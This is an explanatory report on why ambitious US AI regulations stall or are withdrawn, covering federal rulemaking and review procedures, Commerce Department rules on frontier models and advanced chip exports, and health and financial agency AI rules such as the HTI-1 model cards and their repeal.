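# Why ambitious AI rules stall or are withdrawn, and what this predicts for frontier-AI regulation

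## How a rule on AI is made and how it can end

Regulation of artificial intelligence (AI) is binding law on how people build, sell and use AI systems. Since 2022 governments have proposed many new rules, and a large share never became durable law. Officials left some unfinished, withdrew others, and cut others back before they took effect. Some proposals covered particular uses of AI, and others covered frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Lawmakers often define these models by the computing power used to train them.

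In the United States, federal agencies usually set the detailed obligations on companies. They do this through rulemaking, the procedure for issuing binding regulations under a power Congress has granted by statute. The steps follow a fixed order, and at almost every step someone outside the agency can delay or stop the rule.

### From statute to proposed rule

An agency can issue binding rules only if a statute gives it the power to do so. Congress delegates this power largely because agencies have technical expertise and can settle details that a statute leaves open, according to the Congressional Research Service's *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process*. Congress has passed few statutes specifically about AI, so agencies have mostly relied on older laws. Congress can take a power back, or forbid an agency to spend money on writing or enforcing a particular rule.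 Such a spending ban usually lasts no longer than the fiscal year, and it leaves an existing rule legally in force, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Transitions* (2024).

The agency's staff then write a draft. If the draft is "significant", the agency must send it to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), the White House office that reviews such drafts before publication. OIRA's acting head, Clark (2025), in *Interim Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14215*, listed the four tests, any one of which is enough:

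- an effect on the economy of $100 million or more a year, or material harm to such things as a sector, jobs or public safety
- a serious conflict with another agency's action
- a material change to the budget for grants, fees, loans or benefits
- a novel legal or policy issue

Clark added that the last test includes concerns from the major questions doctrine, under which the Supreme Court requires clear authorization from Congress before an agency decides a matter of great economic or political significance. A rule on frontier AI would very likely meet that test even if it cost companies little.

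OIRA circulates the draft to other agencies and White House offices, which check it against the statute and the president's priorities. OIRA also examines the agency's estimate of costs and benefits. This estimate is difficult to make for a frontier-AI rule because many of the harms it aims to prevent have not happened yet and have no agreed monetary value. Companies and other members of the public can request a call with OIRA to argue their case. OIRA then clears the draft, with or without changes, or returns it for reconsideration, unless the agency withdraws it first. Clark describes public return letters as a last resort, which makes OIRA's influence hard to measure. The public log lists the dates and outcome of each review, but not the conversations that led an agency to withdraw a draft.

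OIRA has up to 90 days to review a regulation, with one possible extension of 30 days, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis' *Speeding Up Deregulation Inside OIRA's New Streamlining Memorandum* (2025). In October 2025, an OIRA memorandum shortened the limit to 28 days for most repeals, and to 14 days for repeals of regulations it considers plainly unlawful. The memorandum also urges agencies to skip public comment on repeals, according to E&E News' *White House sets new deadlines for Trump's deregulatory agenda*, although courts had by then repeatedly blocked the administration's proposals.

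Until 2025, this review did not cover independent agencies such as the Federal Trade Commission and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), whose members have traditionally had some autonomy from the president. Executive Order 14215 (Federal Register, 2025) extended the review to them, so the White House can now delay an AI rule from almost any regulator.

Once OIRA clears the draft, the agency publishes it in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, as a proposed rule, which is not yet binding. Section 553, reproduced in the National Archives' *Administrative Procedure Act*, requires the notice to name the legal authority for the rule and give either the rule's terms or a description of its subject.

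### From comments to a rule in force

Anyone may then comment, typically for at least 30 days. The comments go into the docket, the public file of the rulemaking, along with the proposal and the agency's supporting analysis. The agency must consider the comments and reply to the significant ones when it publishes the final rule. Comments can persuade the agency to change the text. They also put objections on record, which a company can later raise in court if the agency answers them badly.

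No general deadline requires the agency to finish. A court can order an agency to take action it has unreasonably delayed, but only where the law requires that action. If the agency proceeds to a final rule and the rule is significant, OIRA reviews it again. The effective date, when the rule becomes law, must normally be at least 30 days after publication. The compliance date, by which companies must do what the rule requires, can be much later.

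An agency can skip notice and comment if it finds "good cause", meaning that the process would be impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest. It then often issues an interim final rule, which takes effect first and which the agency may revise after hearing comments. Section 553 also exempts military and foreign affairs functions, which matters for AI because chip export controls involve foreign policy.

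A new president can halt unfinished rules on the first day in office. *Regulatory Freeze Pending Review* (2025), the order of January 20, 2025, barred agencies from proposing or issuing any rule until an appointee of the new president had approved it. It also directed them to withdraw rules sent to the Federal Register but not yet published, and to consider postponing for 60 days any published rules that had not taken effect. The budget director could exempt urgent rules, including those with a deadline set by statute or court order. Such freezes are routine. The Congressional Research Service lists one for Reagan, Clinton, George W. Bush, Obama, Trump and Biden, each of whom followed a president of the other party.

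A new administration will find it much harder to remove a rule that is final by inauguration day than one that is not. Bowers and Sheffner (2021) explain in *Agency Rescissions of Legislative Rules* that an agency must generally go through a new rulemaking to repeal a final rule, and that courts have treated even a delay of the effective date as a kind of amendment.

### Review by courts and by Congress

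People harmed by a rule can sue, and a court may set the rule aside if the agency acted arbitrarily, exceeded its statutory power, violated the Constitution or skipped a required procedure. Bowers and Sheffner note that courts apply the same scrutiny to a repeal. The agency must give good reasons for the change, address earlier factual findings that contradict those reasons, and consider people who have relied on the old rule.

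Congress can cancel a rule faster under the Congressional Review Act of 1996. Agencies must send each final rule to both houses, and members can then introduce a resolution to cancel it. For 60 days of session, the Senate can use a fast-track procedure in which thirty senators can pull the resolution out of committee, debate lasts at most ten hours, and a simple majority can pass it without facing a filibuster. The president must sign the resolution, or Congress must override a veto. The rule then loses its force immediately, the law treats it as though it had never taken effect, and the agency may not issue one "substantially the same" unless a later statute allows it. The Congressional Research Service's *The Congressional Review Act (CRA)* counts 43 cancelled rules up to October 2026: one in 2001–02, 16 in 2017–18, three in 2021–22 and 23 in 2025–26.

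Those dates follow changes of president because presidents rarely sign resolutions cancelling their own agencies' rules. The GW Regulatory Studies Center at George Washington University found that in 2023 and 2024 members of Congress introduced 208 resolutions and passed 11, all of which President Biden vetoed. If Congress adjourns before the 60 days have run, the act's "lookback" clause restarts the whole period in the next session, which after an election may fall under a new president. In January 2025, this reopened every rule that agencies had submitted on or after August 16, 2024. To keep a rule out of reach, a Biden-era agency had to finish it more than five months before the term ended. An earlier tally by the Congressional Research Service found that 18 of the first 20 cancelled rules came from outgoing administrations.

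The act's reach has since grown. In 2025, Congress cancelled four federal land plans that the Interior Department had never submitted as rules, after the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, classed them as rules (Hart-Curran, *The Congressional Review Act in 2025*, 2026). Congress also cancelled three federal waivers for California's vehicle standards, although GAO had advised that they were not rules. In April 2026, more than a year after Biden left office, both houses voted to reverse a Biden-era moratorium on mining in Minnesota (GW Regulatory Studies Center, *The Continued Evolution of the Congressional Review Act*, 2026). Congress could in principle cancel old guidance on AI too, since the act covers many guidance documents.

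Courts have not settled how strictly the ban on reissuing a cancelled rule applies. In 2017 Congress cancelled a broad FCC privacy rule that included a section on data breaches. The FCC issued a separate data-breach rule in 2024, and in August 2025 a federal appeals court upheld it, rejecting the argument that it was substantially the same as the cancelled rule. The majority compared the two rules as wholes. The dissenting judge compared only the data-breach parts, found only minor differences, and warned that agencies could now evade the act with technical edits. Hart-Curran notes that the judgment may not survive, because the FCC is reviewing the 2024 rule.

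### Instruments other than rules

Governments can also act on AI without rulemaking, and the quicker instruments are generally the easier ones to undo.

| Instrument | Who makes it | Who can undo it | How quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | Congress, with the president's signature or over a veto | Congress, by a new statute; courts, on constitutional grounds | Usually months or years |
| Final rule | An agency with statutory power, after public comment | The agency, by a new rulemaking; courts; Congress | Many months by rulemaking; potentially weeks under the Congressional Review Act |
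| Interim final rule | An agency, without a prior comment round | The same bodies as for a final rule | Much the same |
| Guidance | An agency, usually without comment | The agency; Congress; sometimes courts | Days, if the agency chooses |
| Executive order | The president alone | Any later president; Congress; courts | One day |
| Voluntary commitment | Companies, often at a government's request | Any company that made it | At once, usually without legal penalty |

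Guidance explains how an agency interprets the law or plans to use its powers, but creates no new duties. An executive order mainly directs federal agencies. A president normally needs authority from Congress, and often a rulemaking, to put new duties on private companies.

### The possible endings

A stalled rule is a proposal that the agency has neither finished nor formally dropped. A withdrawn rule is a proposal that the agency formally dropped before it became binding. An agency may also finish a narrowed rule, which covers fewer firms, requires less of them or starts later than proposed. Once a rule is in force, the agency can rescind it through a new rulemaking, Congress can cancel it, or a court can strike it down. Non-enforcement, which is less visible, means that the rule remains law but the agency declines to apply it, as the Commerce Department has done with its AI Diffusion Rule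 on exports of advanced chips and models. A lasting rule stays both in force and in use, and its durability is how long it does so.

Any estimate of how often rules fail depends on what counts as failure. Counting only formal withdrawals misses rules that stall or go unenforced, which may leave no final document. But treating every narrowed rule as a failure overstates the rate, since agencies invite comments in order to improve their drafts.

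### Ambition, timing and four explanations

An ambitious rule covers many firms or uses, imposes large costs, or uses a legal power in a way no agency has before. OIRA's tests and the Congressional Review Act's definition of a major rule both include a cost threshold of $100 million a year. OIRA's test for novel issues roughly covers new uses of legal power. Scope has no official threshold. A rule can be ambitious on only one of these measures. For example, requiring a handful of frontier developers to report their safety tests would be narrow and fairly cheap, but could rest on an untried reading of an old statute.

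Four explanations for the failures are worth testing. If industry opposition is the cause, agencies should change or drop the provisions that companies attacked, even while the same president is in office. If weak legal authority is the cause, courts should strike rules down, or the rules should be withdrawn soon after a ruling against the agency, and rules that Congress expressly ordered should survive more often. If changes of administration are the cause, modest rules should end along with ambitious ones, mostly in the months after an inauguration. If the cause is a fault in the rule itself, such as a definition that ages quickly, people who support regulation should criticize the rule, and a willing agency should be able to fix it and try again.

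In practice, the explanations overlap. A company that objects to a rule's cost will often argue that the agency lacks the authority to issue it, and a new administration may listen to industry when it decides which frozen rules to revive.

Timing causes the most trouble. Many US rules on AI were ambitious and came late in Biden's single term. Suppose an agency had sent a draft to OIRA on January 2, 2024, each of OIRA's two reviews had taken the full 90 days, and the comment period had lasted 30 days. Even if the agency had spent no time reading the comments or revising the text, the final rule would not have cleared review until July 30, 17 days before the lookback window opened. OIRA can work faster, but an ambitious rule needs more analysis and draws more comments.

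Ambition can therefore delay a rule, and the delay can cause it to fail. Researchers who ignore timing when they compare rules will blame ambition for failures that elections caused, while those who compare only rules of the same age will miss the harm that ambition does through delay. The Congressional Research Service reports that the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that studies agency procedure, concluded in 2012 that most late-term rules finished work already under way or met deadlines set outside the agency. So a late date does not show that an agency was rushing to bind the next president. The most informative cases are ambitious rules that agencies proposed early in a presidency, modest rules that they proposed late, and rules in places where the government did not change hands.

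## The Commerce Department's rules on AI models and chips

Many of the most ambitious federal rules on AI have come from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). BIS decides which American technologies require an export license, and it surveys the industries that supply the military. Between January 2024 and February 2026, Commerce drafted four rules that would have covered frontier-AI developers, the chips they depend on, or the cloud companies that rent out those chips, but none is in force today.

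| Rule | First step | Legal basis | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports on large models and computing clusters | Proposed September 11, 2024 | Defense Production Act | Never finished |
| Identity checks on foreign cloud customers | Proposed January 29, 2024 | Emergency economic powers | Never finished |
| AI Diffusion Rule | Published as an interim final rule January 15, 2025 | Export Control Reform Act | Unenforced from May 2025, rescinded November 19, 2026 |
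| "AI Action Plan Implementation" | Sent to OIRA February 26, 2026 | Export Control Reform Act | Withdrawn March 13, 2026 |

### Reports from developers of the largest models

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on October 30, 2023, required Commerce to collect information from companies building the most capable models. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began by sending out a mandatory survey on January 26, 2024. On September 11, it proposed a rule in the Federal Register (2024) that would have made the one-time survey an ongoing requirement.

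A company would have had to email BIS every quarter if it planned to train a model with more than 10^26 operations within the next six months. The same requirement would have applied to anyone acquiring a computing cluster with a theoretical speed above 10^20 operations per second and links between its machines faster than 300 gigabits per second. A cluster running at exactly that speed would take about 11.6 days to perform 10^26 operations. BIS would then have sent the company questions to answer within 30 days. The questions had to cover the security of the training process, who held the model's weights (the numerical parameters produced by training), and the results of any red-teaming, in which testers search a model for dangerous flaws. A company with no further plans would have had to confirm this for seven more quarters.

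The proposal was modest in scope and in the work it required. It did not require any tests, set a safety standard, or let BIS block a model. BIS expected between zero and 15 companies to exceed the thresholds and estimated the total burden at 5,000 hours a year. With 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or roughly two months of one employee's time. BIS noted that the training threshold was above all or virtually all models then in use.

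Its use of legal power was more ambitious. The Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on military supply, lets the president demand reports from companies when studying whether American industry can support national defense. BIS argued that makers of military equipment, intelligence devices and cybersecurity software already used AI and would soon need far more capable models. It said the government therefore had to know who could build such models, how reliable they were, and how well their developers protected them from theft. BIS asked about red-teaming because, it said, the government must also prepare the defense industry for enemies who might use the models to develop weapons.

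That last step was the weakest, since a model's usefulness to a terrorist is weak evidence of its developer's capacity to supply the military. Republican critics had objected since 2023 that Congress did not write the act to supervise commercial software. In BIS's favor, the act expressly mentions industry studies, and BIS had long used it to run mandatory surveys. No court ruled on the question, because BIS never issued a final rule to challenge.

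BIS also asked the public how often companies should report, how it should store their answers, and where to set the thresholds. The proposal was open to objection on all three points. Quarterly notices are frequent for projects that take many months, and details of unreleased models are among a developer's most valuable secrets. The amount of computing used in training is only a rough guide to what a model can do.

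Timing was at least as serious a problem. BIS sent out its survey within 88 days of Biden's order but took 317 days to publish the proposal, which left 131 days until the new presidency. The comment period took up 30 of them. If OIRA had then used its full 90 days to review the final version, BIS would have had 11 days to read the comments and finish the text. Even a rule finished immediately would have been at risk, because the Congressional Review Act's lookback window had opened on August 16, 26 days before the proposal appeared.

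President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025. BIS could in principle have continued, because its power to demand reports came from the statute. But the proposed rule was written to carry out Biden's instructions, and the new leadership showed no sign of wanting to do that. No final rule followed, so the proposal counts as stalled.

### Identity checks on foreign cloud customers

A Chinese company that cannot buy an advanced American chip may still be able to rent one over the internet. BIS advised in 2009, and reaffirmed in 2014, that providing computing power this way was not an export, as the law firm Wiley recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Commerce turned instead to the president's emergency economic powers to regulate renting, and courts have since examined the limits of those powers.

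The Commerce Department's proposal of January 29, 2024 would have made American cloud providers verify the identity of their foreign customers and ensure that their foreign resellers did the same. Providers would also have had to tell the department when a foreign customer trained a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. The identity checks came from an executive order Trump signed on January 19, 2021, the last full day of his first term. Biden's executive order of October 2023 added the reports on AI training.

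Lack of time is a weaker explanation here, because Commerce had 266 days between the close of comments on April 29, 2024, and the inauguration. Finishing before the lookback window opened would have been harder, with only 109 days available, up to 90 of which OIRA could have used for its review. But Commerce did not finish the rule after the window opened either. The longest delay came much earlier, when Commerce took 1,105 days to issue a proposal that Trump had asked for within 180 days in his 2021 order.

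Partisan reversal is not a good explanation either. Trump's own order on identity checks was still in place when he returned to office, and revoking Biden's order removed only the instruction on AI training. Commerce still issued no final rule. In November 2026 it addressed part of the same problem through export controls, by restricting the chips that foreign data centers use to serve Chinese customers.

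### The AI Diffusion Rule

On January 15, 2025, five days before the inauguration, BIS published the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, as an interim final rule. Earlier chip controls had focused on China and other countries of concern, but this rule required licenses for advanced chips worldwide, with exceptions.

The rule sorted countries into three tiers, according to the law firm Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update* (2026). Countries in Tier 1, a group of close allies, were exempt from the license requirement. By default, BIS would approve licenses for Tier 2 and refuse them for Tier 3, which included China. Tier 2 countries also faced national limits on computing power. In *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, an investment newsletter that strongly favors deregulation,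 Gayed (2026) counted more than 120 countries under such limits. The rule also limited how much of their capacity American cloud companies could place outside the allied group.

The rule also controlled software in a new way, by requiring a license for the weights of certain advanced "closed-weight" models, whose developers do not publish the weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without the developer's permission, so the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) treated them much like sensitive hardware. The rule was far more ambitious than the reporting proposal by each measure, including scope, cost and legal novelty.

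On the day the Biden administration announced the rule, Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, argued that it would weaken America's technological lead. The same day, the European Commission objected that the rule restricted sales to some EU members and not others. BIS later retreated "amid protests from industry and U.S. partners and allies", according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

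The rule's dates made it easy for the incoming administration to drop. BIS had made it effective on January 13, two days before publication, so Trump's request that agencies consider postponing rules not yet in effect did not cover it. But according to *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, companies did not have to comply with most of it until May 15, 2025, and with the rest until January 15, 2026, so it required little of anyone in its first four months.

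On May 13, 2025, two days before the main compliance date, Commerce announced that it would not enforce the rule. It promised a formal notice of rescission and a replacement "in the future", according to *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*. The announcement was a press release and did not change any regulation.

Congress could have cancelled the rule under the Congressional Review Act, since it fell within the lookback window. The act bars an agency from reissuing a similar rule once Congress has cancelled one, so an administration that planned its own worldwide chip controls had reason to avoid a cancellation. There is no public evidence that this was why Congress left the rule alone.

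### The replacement withdrawn in March 2026

Commerce sent a replacement to OIRA on February 26, 2026, under the title "AI Action Plan Implementation". Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Sends AI Action Plan Final Rule to OMB* (2026) identified it as the final stage of the AI Diffusion rulemaking under a new name. The government's regulatory agenda had listed a plan to rescind parts of the old rule and issue a more streamlined framework.

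The draft dropped the country tiers and based its requirements on purchase size, according to Tom's Hardware's *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule*. Orders of up to 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 processors would have received quick approval. Buyers planning medium-sized installations would have needed permission to apply for a license, and would have had to disclose how they used the equipment and allow American inspectors on site. For 200,000 or more processors in one country, the buyer's government would probably have had to negotiate with Washington and give security assurances, and the operator would have had to invest in American AI infrastructure.

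Earlier licenses for Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates reportedly required them to invest a dollar in the United States for every dollar they spent on AI infrastructure in their own countries. Tom's Hardware calculated that applying the same condition to other countries would in effect double the cost of a large project. On March 5, Commerce said its new rules would not resemble Biden's framework, which it called "burdensome, overreaching, and disastrous." But people who knew the draft told Freifeld of Reuters that it also seemed quite burdensome.

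Commerce withdrew the draft on March 13, after 15 days. The government's website gave no reason. A former official told Freifeld that the withdrawal probably reflected disagreement within the administration over how to spread American AI abroad while protecting national security. Tom's Hardware, citing Reuters, reported that an official said the proposal was never more than an early draft. That is hard to reconcile with Commerce submitting it for review as a final rule, though agencies do sometimes use the review to settle disputes among themselves.

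Commerce never published the draft, so there are no public comments on it and no official analysis of its costs. Nearly everything known about its contents comes from leaks.

### A press release that was itself a rule

The AI Diffusion Rule was not replaced and stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations, but Commerce acted as though it no longer existed. In November 2025, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked GAO, Congress's audit agency, whether Commerce's May 2025 press release was a rule under the Congressional Review Act. If it was, Commerce should have sent it to Congress before it could take effect.

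GAO answered on May 12, 2026, in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (decision B-337935). It found that the promised rescission was not yet a rule, because Commerce had announced it but had taken none of the steps needed to carry it out. GAO found that the decision not to enforce the original rule did meet the legal definition of a rule, because it applied to every company the original rule covered, had future effect, and changed policy.

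Commerce argued that the release was not a final action, citing a court test for when a company may sue. GAO replied that the test concerns private lawsuits and does not determine when Congress may review an agency's decision. Commerce also argued that it had merely told the public how it would use its enforcement discretion. GAO had accepted that argument before. In 2018, for example, it found that a Justice Department policy of prosecuting everyone who crossed the border illegally was exempt from the act because the policy did not change the underlying immigration law.

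GAO distinguished the chip case by its practical effect. Commerce had set aside a whole body of licensing and reporting duties for everyone, with no end date, rather than ranking violations by importance or delaying penalties for a fixed period. In its reply to GAO, Commerce had itself predicted a "significant positive impact on the marketplace and third parties". GAO took this as confirmation that the announcement had changed companies' rights and duties.

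The decision had little immediate effect. GAO's opinions do not bind Commerce, and Congress could have overturned the non-enforcement policy only with Trump's signature or by overriding his veto. Commerce had not submitted the press release to Congress when the law firm Pillsbury (2026) reviewed the decision. Pillsbury nevertheless warned exporters that the AI Diffusion Rule was still law and that the government has five years to pursue violations. For a shipment made in May 2025, that period runs until May 2030, more than a year into the next presidential term. Companies could argue that they had relied on the press release, but Pillsbury advised them to check new transactions against the rule.

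Non-enforcement also made it hard for companies to tell which older chip controls still applied, because the AI Diffusion Rule had rewritten parts of them. *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) reports that BIS issued guidance on one of these controls on May 31, 2026. The guidance confirmed that a 2023 license requirement still covered subsidiaries of companies based in China, Macau and countries under American arms embargoes, wherever those subsidiaries operated.

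### The rescission of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule on November 19, 2026, 673 days after publishing it. The interim final rule that rescinded it, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), removed the worldwide license requirement and the controls on model weights, among other provisions. In it, BIS confirmed that the old rule "has never been enforced".

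The new rule also added restrictions. A company now needs a license to send advanced chips to a data center anywhere if it knows that the center will provide significant computing power to firms based in China, Macau or an embargoed country. Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", BIS's measure of chip power. By the usual formula, that is roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a model from 2022. Data centers that already serve such customers above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a license. BIS also now requires licenses to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts American-owned companies if the exporter files reports.

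Parts of the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration wrote, are also still in force, although the formal record shows a complete repeal. BIS kept one of the rule's license exceptions, for chip manufacturing, and the worldwide reach of a rule covering foreign-made chips that depend on American technology.

The new rule came out amid a scandal, which may have influenced its timing or terms but cannot be assumed to be the reason the rule exists. The Information's *Trump Administration Working on AI Rule to Curb China's Remote Access* had already reported in August that officials were preparing such a rule. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) called the rule the first policy response to the affair involving Nvidia's former chief executive, Jensen Huang. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) pointed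 to suspicions that Megaspeed, a data-center company with an office in Singapore, had sold Chinese companies remote access to American chips.

### Why export rules are quick to issue and quick to set aside

Section 1762 of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts export rules from the ordinary requirements of advance notice, public comment and a delay before taking effect. BIS could therefore bind companies with the AI Diffusion Rule before hearing from them, and could repeal it in the same way. The section also excludes the Administrative Procedure Act's provisions on judicial review, so a company cannot bring the usual claim that BIS acted arbitrarily or failed to justify a change of course. It is left mainly with constitutional claims and arguments that BIS exceeded its powers.

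Finalizing a rule before inauguration day therefore gives export rules very little of the protection it gives most federal rules. BIS accepted comments on the November 2026 rule until January 19, 2027, two months after the rule took effect. A later administration could undo it just as quickly.

An administration can reverse itself just as easily. In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended its restrictions on blacklisted foreign companies to their affiliates. That November it suspended the change for a year as part of a trade truce with China, and in November 2026 it prolonged the suspension to January 10, 2027. *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) cites section 1762 as the reason it needed no public comment. BIS did not consider the comments it had received on the original rule before prolonging the suspension, and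 said it would do so in later rulemakings. In January 2026 BIS also used a final rule, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), to ease its policy on exporting some advanced chips to China.

BIS could have repealed the AI Diffusion Rule with a single notice, but the rule remained on the books for 18 months after the non-enforcement announcement. The likely reason is that Commerce wanted to publish the repeal and the replacement together, and the administration could not agree on a replacement. The regulatory agenda paired the two, the March 2026 draft failed, and the repeal came as one part of a larger rule. This account also fits an unusual statement in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the November rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury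 and the National Security Council, not by Commerce alone.

The exemption removes the public and, for the most part, the courts from the process, but not the White House or rival departments. So when a chip rule fails before publication, it is reasonable to suspect an internal dispute, but outsiders have very little evidence to test this.

### Separating ambition from timing

The AI Diffusion Rule was very ambitious and very late, so its history alone cannot show which of the two made it fail. A useful comparison is the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), which the same officials published on January 16, 2025, one day after the AI Diffusion Rule. It was also an interim final rule about advanced chips, issued under the same statute. It required chip manufacturers and packagers to presume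 that certain advanced chips fell under the strictest controls unless, for instance, an approved company had designed or packaged them.

The due-diligence rule was published four days before the inauguration and survived the change of administration. In April 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) extended a deadline in the rule, which would have been pointless if the new administration had meant to abandon it. In November 2026 BIS made the rule stricter by reducing the number of ways to overcome the presumption. Being published late in Biden's term was therefore not enough by itself to end a chip rule.

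The two rules differed in several ways, however. The due-diligence rule was narrower, and BIS presented it as a response to public requests for clearer procedures. It helped enforce existing limits on China, which both parties supported, while the AI Diffusion Rule imposed new limits on friendly countries. The comparison suggests that the AI Diffusion Rule's content mattered, but it does not show whether the decisive feature was the rule's cost to industry, its effect on allies, or its place in Biden's wider AI policy. Timing may also have mattered, since a second Biden administration or a Harris administration might well have enforced the rule despite Nvidia's objections.

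The March 2026 draft supports the view that the rules' content contributed to their failure. The same administration wrote and dropped the draft, and no court had ruled against BIS. Like its predecessor, the draft would have set terms for AI chip sales across most of the world. Both failures fit the idea that worldwide licensing is hard to sustain under either party because it forces trade-offs among chip sales, relations with allies and security. But two failures are weak evidence for such a general claim, and industry pressure after the draft leaked could have produced the same result.

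Case histories are most reliable when dates rule out an explanation. The change of president cannot have caused the March 2026 withdrawal, and a lack of time before the inauguration cannot fully explain the unfinished cloud proposal. Case histories are much weaker evidence of why officials made their choices. Commerce's press release would have described the AI Diffusion Rule as bad policy in much the same way whether the department was responding to its own analysis, to Nvidia or to the president's wish to undo Biden's work. Internal emails, successive drafts and meeting records could distinguish these motives, but few are public.

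These four cases also cannot reliably show how often AI rules fail in general. They are well known partly because they failed, and all came from one department working on national security. Three were made outside the notice-and-comment procedure or in areas where the president has unusual freedom to act.

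## AI rules from other federal agencies

Most federal agencies cannot skip public comment as freely as the Bureau of Industry and Security can, so their AI rules are a better test of whether ambition or bad timing makes a rule fail. Between August 2022 and January 2025, agencies responsible for health, housing, finance, communications and road safety proposed nine rules on AI or the data it uses. They finished three, all proposed by mid-2023.

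### Three rules finished before the 2024 election

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law, bans discrimination based on race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programs that receive federal money. On August 4, 2022, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) proposed a rule to carry it out. HHS had clear legal authority, because the proposed rule, *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs and Activities* (2022), could cite a clause in which Congress expressly authorized such regulations. HHS published the final rule on May 6, 2024, according to the Federal Register. That was 102 days before the Congressional Review Act's lookback window opened.

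One section of the rule covers "patient care decision support tools", which range from AI models to simple flowcharts. Hospitals, insurers and others under the rule must take steps to identify and reduce discrimination when they use these tools, according to The Salus Group's *HHS Issues New Rule to Strengthen Nondiscrimination Protections*. For example, a hospital must make reasonable efforts to learn whether a tool uses race as an input. The tool's developer has no duty under this section unless the rule covers the developer for another reason.

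In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi struck down the rule's provisions on gender identity, according to LeadingAge's *HHS No Longer Enforcing Prohibition Against Gender Identity Discrimination*. HHS (2026) then told health providers that the rule's core protections remained in effect. The section on decision tools has therefore outlasted a change of president and a successful lawsuit against the rule. This is only weak evidence that the Trump administration accepts AI regulation, because the section is a small part of a rule that takes up more than 500 pages in *Notice of Final Rule* (2024), and opponents sued over other parts.

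The second finished rule concerns automated valuation models, the programs that estimate a home's value for mortgage lenders. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required financial regulators to set quality standards for these models. Six agencies proposed a joint rule on June 21, 2023, and published the final rule on August 7, 2024, nine days before the lookback window opened. Lenders must adopt policies that give them high confidence in the estimates, guard against manipulated data, prevent conflicts of interest and provide for random testing. The agencies added a fifth requirement, compliance with anti-discrimination law, under a clause that let them include other factors. Each lender can decide how to meet the standards.

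This rule took effect on October 1, 2025, eight months into Trump's second term, and appears to remain in force. Congress's order protects it to some degree, because the agencies could loosen the standards but could not lawfully abolish them without a new statute. The order did little to speed up the agencies, which took almost 13 years to publish a proposal.

The third rule, HTI-1, was the most ambitious in its treatment of AI. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), a part of HHS that certifies software for electronic health records, issued it. ONC (2024) presented the rule as carrying out the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, but Congress had not ordered the AI provisions, which relied on ONC's general power to set certification criteria. Certification is voluntary, but more than 96% of hospitals and 78% of office-based physicians use certified software,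 according to Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

ONC proposed HTI-1 in April 2023 and published the final rule on January 9, 2024. Developers had to comply from December 31, 2024, according to JD Supra's *Understanding ONC’s Health AI Transparency and Risk Management Regulatory Framework*. A developer whose certified software offered a predictive tool, such as a warning that a patient may have sepsis, had to give users a "model card" with 31 facts about the tool, covering who built and paid for it, what data it learned from, how well it performed and its known risks. Developers also had to manage the risks of their tools.

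### The repeal of the model cards

On December 29, 2025, ONC proposed removing both the model cards and the risk-management duty as part of HTI-5, a wider deregulatory rule. According to the law firm Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*, ONC's main reasons were that there was little evidence the cards helped in patient care and that the removal fitted the White House's policy of deregulating AI.

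The final version appeared on October 28, 2026, and takes effect on December 28, according to GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*, so the model-card requirement remains law for a few more weeks. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a blog post on AI in hospitals, reports that a large majority of commenters opposed the removal. ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the cards while treating patients. Some commenters replied that the cards were mainly for the hospital staff who choose software and check its safety. ONC may well be right about clinicians, but that does not answer the objection about these other staff.

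ONC did give way on other matters. *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that the agency had planned to remove 34 of the program's 60 certification criteria, but removed only 14 and revised seven. The EHR Association (2026), which represents makers of health-record software, was pleased that ONC had dropped some proposals the association had questioned. Its statement does not mention model cards, so it cannot show that the industry had them removed.

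The estimated savings do not settle the question either, because they cover all of HTI-5, much of which has nothing to do with AI. HHS valued them at $1.55 billion. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) breaks this down as $108.1 million a year, continuing indefinitely and discounted at 7%.

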